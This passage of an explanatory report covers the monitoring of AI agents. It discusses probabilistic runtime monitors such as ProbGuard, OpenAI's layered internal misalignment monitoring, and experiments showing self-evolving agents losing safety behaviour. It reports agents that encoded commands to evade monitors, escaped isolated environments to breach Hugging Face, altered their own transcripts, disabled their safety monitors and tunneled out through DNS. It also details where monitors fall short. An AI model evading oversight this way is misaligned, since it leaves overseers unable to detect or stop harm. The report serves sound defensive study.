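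| ProbGuard, halt at 50% risk | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, halt at 70% risk | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, prompt the model to reconsider at 10% risk | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. It completed many more when the model was prompted to reconsider. At the two higher halting thresholds, ProbGuard did worse than AgentSpec on both measures, so prediction was not generally better than checking rules at the last moment. Runs that became unsafe could still count as completed, so the table doesn't show how many tasks the agent completed safely.

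The driving experiment used Apollo, an autonomous driving system that is not a language model. ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a stricter setting in which ProbGuard intervened when the estimated risk exceeded 30 percent. Reacting to lower risks gives earlier warnings but can also flag more safe runs. The test scenarios came from a collection known to produce traffic violations, so violations were far more common than in ordinary driving.

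Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not test ProbGuard on email and banking agents like those in AgentDojo. They argued in the first version of the paper that such benchmarks fix the user's goals and limit randomness, which makes violations easier to predict. They may be right about the benchmarks, but without those tests there is no direct evidence of how well ProbGuard would work for the payments assistant. Early warning is also probably less useful for the assistant than in driving, because a gate can stop most of the assistant's violations when it proposes a payment.

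In tests of the first version, the model checker took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Calculating each state's risk in advance and storing it in a table cut the average to between 5 and 28 milliseconds, depending on the number of states. This works because the chain stays fixed while the agent runs.

### How much data the guarantee needs

*ProbGuard* provides a "probably approximately correct" statistical guarantee. If the developer collects enough data, the estimated chance of a violation differs from the true chance by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof first shows that with enough visits to each state, every estimated transition probability is accurate. It then limits how much the remaining small errors can grow when the checker combines the estimates over a whole run. The errors can grow a lot if the agent may loop many times before it finishes.

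The required sample is large. One example in the paper's first version uses a chain with ten states, an ε of 5 percentage points and a δ of 1 percent. For a state whose most common next step accounts for 20 percent of departures, the developer needs about 1,087 recorded departures. The paper's abstract says the analysis describes how much data certification would take, but it doesn't claim that the chains in the experiments met that requirement.

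In the two-state example, a few dozen runs would give only a rough estimate of the risk. Thirty-four runs could produce the example's exact probabilities, with 40 departures from "start", 8 of them to "risky", and 2 violations among those 8. But an estimate of 0.25 based on 2 violations out of 8 has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 59 percent. Even if the other probabilities were exact, the risk from "risky" could then be anywhere between about 9 and 64 percent, so the developer couldn't tell whether that state belonged above or below the 20 percent threshold.

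An error of 5 percentage points may also be too large to be useful. If a company tolerates one violation in 1,000 runs, an estimate of 2 percent with that margin could mean a risk anywhere from zero to 7 percent. Reducing the margin to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as much data. A conformal certificate for a judge also needs many labelled violations when the target is strict.

### When the agent changes

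The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves as it did when the developer recorded the runs. If the assistant changes so that it enters "risky" with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, the true risk rises to 14.3 percent in "start" and 35.7 percent in "risky", but the monitor still uses 5.9 and 29.4 percent.

The effect of this depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 20 percent, the monitor still intervenes in the right state, but it now halts 400 runs in 1,000 instead of 200. With a threshold of 32 percent, it never intervenes, because the old estimate for the "risky" state is below the threshold while the true risk is above it. The monitor still runs normally and returns a precise number, so its output doesn't reveal the error.

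ProbGuard does not update its chain while the agent runs. A developer could build a new chain after each change to the agent, but the monitor has no valid estimate until enough runs of the new version have been recorded. The developer also has to notice the change, which is harder with a self-evolving agent that can rewrite its own memory between tasks.

AgentGuard, a framework Koohestani proposed in 2025, keeps updating its model of the agent's behavior while the agent works. (A later system for coding agents has the same name.) Each tool call is recorded as a transition. A background program uses these transitions to update the model's probabilities and periodically runs a model checker on the updated model. If a result passes a threshold, the program can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

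AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of tool from the uncertain result of using it. The checker can then calculate the highest chance of success over all the ways the agent might choose its tools. The real agent may do worse, because it may not always make the best choice. Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. If the estimated number of remaining steps is very high, RepairAgent could be stuck in a loop, and the monitor could then end the run. The work is a proof of concept and reports no measured effect on safety.

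Continued learning reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the learner has recorded 1,000 departures from "start", 200 of them to "risky", when the true probability of entering "risky" doubles to 0.4. After 100 more departures, 40 of them to "risky", the combined estimate is only 240/1,100, or 21.8 percent. The calculated risk from "start" is then 6.5 percent, less than half the true 14.3 percent. Discarding old records would let the estimate catch up sooner, but an estimate based on fewer runs would vary more by chance. Koohestani points to existing learning algorithms for changing environments. He also notes that repeatedly checking the whole model can add substantial overhead for complex agents. ProbGuard's table of stored risks would not help unless the monitor recalculated it after each update.

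### What the states leave out

A Markov chain assigns the same risk to every situation in a state. Suppose half of the assistant's visits to "risky" involve a convincing forged invoice, which it pays with probability 0.45, and the other half involve a clumsy one, which it pays with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.25, so the monitor reports 29.4 percent for both, but the actual risks are about 48 and 11 percent. With a 40 percent threshold, the monitor would let the assistant continue with the convincing forgery.

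A table in the first version of *ProbGuard* may show the same problem. In one driving scenario, the estimated chance of a collision was 47.15 percent when the car was almost stationary with no pedestrian or priority vehicle ahead, but 41.58 percent when it was moving faster on an equally clear road. The paper suggests that hidden objects might explain the high risk for the slow car. The state may also group together cars that have safely given way and cars about to pull out.

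Wang, Poskitt and colleagues defend their assumption of independent data by noting that each recorded episode starts with a newly sampled task and environment. This helps make separate runs independent, but it doesn't ensure that the current state contains everything relevant to the next step. They also acknowledge that their chains don't represent elapsed time. Such a chain couldn't directly estimate the chance of missing a 24-hour confirmation deadline, although a developer could add a condition such as "less than an hour remains".

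Someone also has to choose the states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hand-written states take a lot of work to write and break easily when the agent, its tools or its memory format changes. Its system learns states from traces with a decision tree, which groups situations by how well they predict the agent's next tool. The developer still chooses which variables to record, and the step that would refine the states after a suspicious result is unfinished.

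Grouping situations by the next tool may miss differences in danger. A payment to the plumber and a payment to an attacker use the same transfer tool, so a tree trained this way may not separate them. TriCEGAR also treats transitions it has never observed as absent. This helps detect anomalies because a new transition stands out, but it gives a violation that has never happened a risk of zero, whereas ProbGuard's α would give it a small positive risk.

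The monitor can also misread a well-chosen state. If a condition such as "this email contains personal data" depends on a detector, the detector's errors affect the risk estimate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance of a violation that holds however such errors are correlated. For example, suppose a leak requires two detectors to fail, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a leak is 1 percent. If both detectors fail on the same emails, it is 10 percent, so a sound bound must be at least that high. The paper reports a better trade-off between security and utility than earlier methods on benchmarks for terminal and tool-calling agents. The bound still depends on accurate failure rates for the detectors.

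Developers can test some of these assumptions before they rely on a chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a procedure that checks whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state is already known. The procedure also compares the chain's predicted times to success with the observed times. If either test fails, the developer should divide the traces into more uniform groups before combining their counts.

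In a simulation study of seven agent frameworks, the researchers fitted chains to half the traces and tested them on the other half. At every step, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded was within 5.3 percentage points of the observed share. The researchers have not yet validated the method on raw runs from τ-bench or SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. They also compared only times to success, so a chain could pass their test and still estimate the risk of a rare violation poorly.

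## Monitoring a developer's own agents at scale

AI companies run agents on their own code and computers, often before anyone outside the company can use the models. These agents run far more sessions than staff could read, so the companies have other models read the sessions. OpenAI's system is the best documented, although most of the public information about it comes from OpenAI.

### The monitor of March 2026

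In March 2026, OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor the agents that write code for its employees. The monitor read everything an agent had read and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed sessions after they ended, so it could not stop an action in progress. OpenAI said the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. But if an agent deleted the wrong directory ten minutes into a three-hour session, the review would start almost three hours later.

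In its first five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, it raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 at a moderate level, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. Some agents had encoded their commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this behavior to the models being too eager to finish the task and said it had found no sign of other motives.

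The lack of top-level alerts is weak evidence that nothing serious happened, because OpenAI did not know how much the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported independently, but employees are most likely to notice conspicuous behaviour.

### An evaluation without a monitor

The 99.9 percent figure applied only to coding traffic. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the technology news site Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged that its misalignment monitors were not running in those evaluations.

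Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the incident did not prove monitoring ineffective, because nobody had switched the monitor on. He quotes OpenAI's claim that the system it had deployed by the time of its August report would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

Henry also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of those it evaluated. A monitor that reads only transcripts could therefore be reading text that the agent has changed.

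### Four layers of review

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a cascade of four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many problems as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. It is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5 percent of the traffic they don't flag to layer 1.

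That sample can reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the probes miss, but it will seldom catch a particular act. If the probes miss some kind of misbehaviour completely, each instance has a 5 percent chance of reaching layer 1. The chance that at least one of n independent instances reaches it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50 percent at 14 instances and 90 percent at 45. OpenAI could also multiply the number of violations found in the sample by 20 to estimate how many the probes miss. Three violations would suggest about 60 in all the unflagged traffic, though the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 175.

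Traffic from employees' use of Codex and from reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1, according to NDTV Profit.

Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For traffic that skips the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its prompt. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so the agent may do a lot before this review. OpenAI says it is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

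In layer 2, an investigating agent reconstructs a suspicious case. It can read the monitored agent's full history, run code in an isolated environment, and look up what an evaluation was meant to test. It needs to know the evaluation's purpose because breaking into a server may be the assigned task in a cybersecurity test but a violation elsewhere. OpenAI uses one investigator to find incidents that need intervention and another to find behaviour that researchers should study.

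Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use. It compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and earlier incidents before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. A network log could show a connection to an outside server even if the agent had removed the record of it from the transcript. For other work, the layer 2 investigator can alert staff directly.

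Training continues while the investigations run, although some critical alerts automatically pause the affected work. OpenAI also leaves the reward for a flagged training sample unchanged, because it had earlier found that models penalised for incriminating reasoning can learn to hide it and keep misbehaving. However, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks the flags during a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify the run. If developers repeatedly adjust training until the flags disappear, this might create a weaker form of the same pressure on models to hide incriminating reasoning.

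OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol found significantly more cases than those built on two related models, partly because the company had tuned the instructions for Sol. It did not publish the detection rates.

### The reported delays

OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. OpenAI knew the incident in detail before it ran the test, and agents in a recording can't change their tactics when someone responds.

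A second figure comes from a real incident in September. During a training run, a model in a supposedly isolated environment reached the internet through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI says the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. The incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the model would do, but it is a single case that the monitors caught and doesn't show how many similar ones they missed.

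### Coverage, detection delay and response time

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor examines. Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to the first alert. Response time runs from that alert until a person or program stops the agent or limits the damage.

A monitor can prevent harm only if all three are good enough. Let c be the share of violations that happen in covered activity and d the share of those that the monitor detects. Let q be the share of detected violations for which detection delay plus response time is shorter than the time until the harm occurs. Then

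share of violations stopped in time = c × d × q

OpenAI's accounts give only some of these quantities.

| Case | Coverage | Detection delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding monitor, March | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Rest of the session, plus the review | Serious cases sent to a person within 30 minutes |
| July incident | No misalignment monitors in the evaluations | No alert from those monitors | None triggered by them |
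| Replay of July | The recorded behaviour | About 30 minutes | Not tested |
| September training run | Monitored | Within 15 minutes | Review began 3 minutes later; time to containment not given |
| Internal Codex use, October | All traffic | Depends on the length of the turn | Paging switched off |

In July, c was zero for the activity that mattered, so a faster monitor elsewhere would have made no difference. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began to look. That delay would have been short enough in July, when the breach came more than a day after the escape. It would be too long for the payments assistant, which still needs a gate because its transfer might be final within seconds.

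Even if layer 1 runs every 30 minutes, an act just after one check may go unchecked for half an hour. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within another 15 minutes, so a person might first hear of the act 45 minutes after it happened, not counting the time the reviewer takes.

The time an alert arrives can matter more than the speed of the monitoring software. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all work. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic can do so only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. The July incident began in an evaluation, so an alert about a similar one today might not reach staff until working hours. If an alert came at 6 p.m. on a Friday and staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would be 63 hours, about twice the margin in the replay.

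An automatic pause would remove much of this delay. OpenAI says it is working on one that takes effect if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. But a false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work.

Wider coverage can also slow the response. If a company monitors twice as many sessions at the same false-alarm rate, its staff receive about twice as many false alarms. OpenAI's Codex monitoring is an extreme example, since it reportedly has complete coverage but doesn't page anyone. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends monitoring high-stakes deployments more heavily than routine ones, which would leave reviewers more time for the cases that could do most damage. This depends on recognising dangerous deployments in advance, and in July OpenAI had left a cybersecurity evaluation unmonitored.

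### An outside estimate of coverage

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026 and published a summary on 22 October. According to CNA, they estimated that about 75 to 94 percent of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a more capable model was eligible for monitoring. They also found several weaknesses in the system, and METR has not evaluated OpenAI's fixes.

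The 99.9 percent figure from March covered coding traffic and an earlier period, so the estimate doesn't directly contradict it, but it shows how much a coverage figure depends on what the company counts. The monitor can also miss violations in "eligible" traffic. If violations were spread evenly over the traffic, the monitor detected 90 percent of those it could examine, and staff responded in time to 80 percent of the alerts, the system would stop between 54 and 68 percent of violations. With full coverage and the same two rates, it would stop 72 percent.

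Violations may not be spread evenly. An agent that knows which work goes unmonitored could misbehave there, which would make c lower than the share of traffic covered. Coverage can also shrink even when agents aren't trying to avoid monitoring. OpenAI reported in October that agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened its monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

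The outside review was a small pilot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public version is a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their estimate predates the expansion.

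OpenAI now claims much wider coverage. In October, it said it monitored every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the claim to all internal tool-using deployments of frontier models. No outside group has published an estimate for the expanded system.

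### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring its own agents, which write code and act on internal systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". The roadmap is a plan, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's measured delays.

Anthropic described many of its internal monitoring and security systems in a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and let a METR researcher, David Rein, attack some of them for three weeks. METR (2026) says he found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic has since fixed some of them. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report. The exercise also produced records of agents carrying out covert attacks, which can serve as test cases for a monitor.

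METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI developers' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. Monitoring mainly affects the opportunity, because an agent with the means and motive may still fail if someone notices early enough.

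Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026, one of Meta's internal agents exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Damage from such an exposure can begin at once, so faster detection would reduce the harm but not prevent it.

### Network logs or AI reviewers

The technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs and traditional analysis to AI monitors. He argues in an article by Inc. Russia that a malicious model may suspect that another model is watching it and try to deceive the monitor. He also faults OpenAI and Anthropic for monitoring their networks too loosely.

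The altered transcripts from July support part of his argument. A separate machine can record every connection an agent makes, and the agent can't change that record by writing something misleading in its transcript. But the record must be stored where the agent can't reach it. The July agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and might have been able to alter records stored there.

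Willison's position is strongest for escapes and data leaks, which usually involve a connection. A log is much less useful when an agent misleads its user or manipulates a test score, because neither has to produce unusual traffic. The log may also show that an agent uploaded a file but not whether the user had asked for it. Someone also has to interpret the records. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who took part in the July investigation, told Inc. Russia that there was too much data to make sense of without AI.

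The head of Embroidery, which builds monitoring systems, takes the opposite view from Willison and calls the model's written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble. That may have been true of the July agents, which recorded plans to manipulate evidence, but written reasoning is a less dependable basis for future monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that if monitorability keeps falling as it did with GPT-6 Astra, confidence in its current monitoring would probably soon drop significantly for many kinds of misbehaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next Astra model evades such monitoring even better in some tests.

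OpenAI's layer 3 combines the two kinds of evidence, but according to Diario TI and NDTV Profit, it consults network records after earlier layers have flagged a transcript. If an agent fools the reviewer in layer 1, the comparison may never happen. Suppose a reviewer detects 80 percent of escapes and a network check independently detects 70 percent. Requiring both to agree catches 56 percent, while accepting an alarm from either catches 94 percent. Accepting either also passes on the false alarms of both checks, which is a serious drawback for a company that already limits how often it pages people.

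A network check records only the traffic that passes through it. In October, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended that operators route any network access their agents need through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The check is simplest when agents need no outside access, because code can then treat any outside connection as a violation, including DNS queries like those in September. OpenAI now holds that it should train frontier models this way, without live internet access. But an employee's coding agent may need to download software or read documentation, so a connection alone doesn't show that it broke a rule.

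## Why assurance may lapse when an agent changes itself

Suppose a developer tests the payments assistant on 200 batches of invoices, finds no violations and puts it into service. A month later, the assistant has added dozens of notes to its memory and written two new tools. The tests covered the assistant before these changes, so whether they still count as evidence depends on what the assistant changed and on exactly what the developer tested or proved.

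### What counts as self-evolution

Chen and colleagues describe an agent at step t by four parts that can change:

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

Θ stands for the model's weights, M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for the workflow, which is the order of the agent's steps and the way several agents share work. One cycle of self-evolution turns Aₜ into Aₜ₊₁:

1. The agent acts on a task and produces a trace.
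2. It receives feedback, such as a user's rating or a test result.
3. An update mechanism turns the trace and the feedback into a set of candidate updates.
4. A selection rule picks one candidate or none. It uses an estimate of each candidate's usefulness and whatever evidence of safety and permission the system requires.
5. The system adopts the selected update, sometimes after revising it, or quarantines it.

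In the earlier example, after the plumber's three trouble-free invoices, the candidates might be a note that this plumber usually sends invoices on Fridays, a note that these invoices need no confirmation, and no update. A rule that selects whichever candidate saves the most steps would select the no-confirmation note.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts a change as an update only if it has a lasting effect on how the agent acts. Ordinary context doesn't count. An invoice in the prompt affects the assistant's next call, but its influence ends if the harness discards it after the session. Searching a fixed address book isn't an update either, but adding a payee to it can be.

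Scheduled retraining also falls outside the definition. If a company retrains the model every month on data that its engineers choose, the model changes but the agent doesn't change itself. Evidence about the old model may still lapse, but the company knows when the new version will arrive and can test it first, whereas a self-evolving assistant may go through several versions in an afternoon.

Gao and colleagues also require the agent to make its updates in order to improve its future performance. A note that the assistant saves for another reason can still change what it does next, so the broader definition from Chen and colleagues is more useful for safety questions.

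### The argument that evidence doesn't carry over

The case for doubting old evidence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence that an agent is safe concerns one version of it.
2. An update can change the behaviour on which that evidence rested.
3. The process that selects updates rewards success at tasks.
4. The evidence therefore doesn't carry over to the next version by itself.

The first two premises are enough for the conclusion. If the developer tested Aₜ, and Aₜ₊₁ may behave differently, the tests alone don't show that Aₜ₊₁ is safe. The premise about task success supports the stronger claim that updates are more likely than arbitrary changes to make an agent less safe. Without that premise, updates might improve safety as often as they harm it.

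The developer lacks evidence about the new version, but that isn't evidence that the new version is dangerous. The developer may be able to fill the gap by showing that an update can't affect the tested behaviour. For example, a note about the plumber's opening hours probably won't lead the assistant to pay a stranger, but someone has to show that.

### Evidence that survives an update

Some evidence doesn't depend on which version of the agent is running. The earlier proof of the daily cap assumed nothing about the model, so it still holds after an update that makes the assistant careless or even malicious.

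| Evidence from before the update | What it describes | What the developer has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The old version on the chosen tasks | Evidence about the new version only if the update can't affect the results |
| Risk estimated from recorded runs | How often the old version moved between states | An estimate that may be out of date |
| A judge's error rates | The judge's verdicts on actions the old version proposed | The same judge, perhaps facing actions that it finds harder |
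| Proof about a gate | The gate's response to any proposed call | The same guarantee, if its assumptions still hold |

A gate's guarantee covers only the rules it encodes. The cap doesn't prevent the assistant from paying a forged invoice for $600. Before the no-confirmation note, the user could catch such a forgery when asked to confirm the payment. The note removed that safeguard without changing the gate.

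The guarantee can also lapse if the assistant creates an action that the gate doesn't recognise. Suppose the gate checks calls to `transfer`, and the assistant writes a tool called `settle_invoice` that contacts the bank's payment interface directly. The gate's running total would leave out every payment made through the new tool. The developer could prevent this by giving the bank password only to the gate, so every tool has to send its payments through the gate. The developer could instead block all tools that the gate doesn't recognise, but then the assistant would gain little from writing tools.

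Finally, the guarantee holds only if the assistant cannot edit the gate or its running totals. Even without a hostile motive, the assistant could reset the totals during a routine clean-up of old files, much as OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring during ordinary coding work.

Permissions raise a similar problem. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal that attaches two limits to each permission. One lists the changes the agent can undergo without losing the permission, and the other caps what the permission can ever allow. For example, a user might permit payments of up to $1,000 a day to the plumber, provided the assistant still asks for confirmation. The no-confirmation note would cancel this permission, even though a $600 payment is below the cap. To apply this rule, the harness must identify which updates affect a permission.

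### Experiments on four kinds of update

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether updates to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow change its safety-relevant behaviour. They call self-evolution "misevolution" when it leads to unintended and undesirable results. This table gives one main result for each kind of update and the effect of a simple remedy.

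| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt projects with hidden malicious code | Not measured | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

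#### Weights

The weights result comes from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model generates coding problems, solves them and learns from the outcome. Shao and colleagues compared four models, each with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. A drop of 4.5 points could be partly due to chance, but safety scores also fell in every other comparison the paper tabulates for these models. When the researchers repeated the training for two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

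The remedy was a short round of extra training that favoured the safer response in each of 1,000 pairs. It recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points that one model had lost.

The researchers also tested SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by setting itself harder and harder tasks. On 140 risky tasks, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent after training. The paper's main text attributes this to a loss of risk awareness. An example in the appendix suggests another explanation, that training made the agent better at finishing tasks, including harmful ones. In that example, the untrained agent avoided a dangerous button on a phishing page only because it failed to get that far. Under either explanation, a test of the untrained agent would have underestimated the trained agent's risk.

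#### Memory

Refusals fell most in SE-Agent, a coding agent with a similar name. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 software repair problems over three rounds and distilled its attempts into a memory of strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, once without the memory and once with it. Going by the reported percentages, it refused 159 requests without the memory and 87 with it. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, and the other 40 responses with the memory were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

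The model's weights were the same in both tests, but the prompts differed in more than the memories. Without memory, the model received a one-sentence instruction to be a helpful coding assistant, while with memory it received the stored strategies and an instruction to learn from previous successful tasks. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the memories' content from that of a longer prompt that encourages the model to build on past success. The wording clearly mattered, because refusals rose to 66.9 percent when the researchers added that the memories were only for reference and that the model must decide independently.

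In another experiment, the agent's memory contained records of which actions had pleased users. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history that favoured the wrong action. In one case, the history listed a 99 percent success rate for reassuring patients and 1 percent for sending them to an emergency room. Gemini 2.5 Pro then told a user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply. Without the memory, none of the seven models tested chose an unsafe action.

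The paper reports that leading models including GPT-5 followed the misleading history in more than 60 percent of cases, which is true of the average but not of every model. In the one run for which the paper gives counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 39 of 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced the average from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so these results show how models respond to badly skewed feedback but not how often real feedback is that skewed.

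Memory can change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, researchers tested an agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A developer who tested the agent at round 50 would have found no sign that its behaviour was about to change.

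#### Tools

The researchers studied tools that agents write for themselves by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive and later used it on an archive that could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, the models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. The worst model, GPT-4o, did so in 76 percent of cases, and the paper's introduction cites "over 76%" rather than the average.

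In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely. Inspecting each new tool would therefore miss many of these problems. The experiment is weaker evidence about change over time, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

The researchers also hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, producing 371 test cases, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28 percent of the cases. But the researchers had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference, which discouraged the inspection that the test was meant to measure. When they asked the models to assess safety first, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69.0 percent. The test doesn't show how many harmless projects the models would also refuse under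 that instruction.

#### Workflow

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for the arrangement of steps that scores best on coding problems. The search started with a single step in which the model wrote an answer. In the winning workflow, the model wrote three answers and chose among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, even though nothing in this arrangement looks unsafe.

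A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If each attempt refused independently with probability 0.363, and the model always chose an answer with code when there was one, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. The probability of that is 0.363³, or about 4.8 percent. Three attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the close match with the measured rate may be partly a coincidence. In the paper's worked example, the model chose the most complete piece of malware because it best fitted the request.

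Whether Qwen2.5-72B was more vulnerable to workflow changes or to memory depends on the measure. The paper concludes that it was more vulnerable to workflow changes, and successful attacks did rise more after the workflow change. But refusals fell more with memory, by 34.4 percentage points compared with 30.7 with the new workflow.

These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the rates could be quite different for current ones. The experiments show that each kind of update can change safety-relevant behaviour, which is all the argument requires, but not that every update does. Most of them measure what the model agrees to do, so they apply to developers who rely on the model's refusals rather than on a gate that would block the action anyway.

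### Whether selection favours unsafe updates

The usual objective of a self-evolving agent supports the premise about task success. Gao and colleagues define it as finding the update strategy f that maximises the sum of the agent's scores over a sequence of tasks:

maximise over f: U(Π₀, 𝒯₀) + U(Π₁, 𝒯₁) + … + U(Πₙ, 𝒯ₙ)

Here Πⱼ is the version of the agent that attempts task 𝒯ⱼ, and U scores its performance. An update that raises the score counts as good even if it removes a safeguard, unless a developer builds safety into U or adds a separate safety requirement.

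In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, task performance usually rose while safety fell. SE-Agent solved 60 percent of its repair problems after evolution, up from 46 percent. The accuracy of AFlow's workflow on a set of coding problems rose from 81.6 to 93.3 percent. A selection rule based only on these scores would have accepted both updates.

Selection could favour unsafe updates if a shortcut earns good feedback. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate updates are unsafe. If the selection rule adopts 30 percent of candidates regardless of safety, about 5 percent of the adopted updates will be unsafe. But if unsafe updates get better ratings because they skip confirmations, the rule might adopt 60 percent of them and still 30 percent of the others, which would raise the unsafe share to about 9.5 percent. If each adopted update is an independent draw, the chance of at least one unsafe update among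 20 would increase from 64 to about 86 percent.

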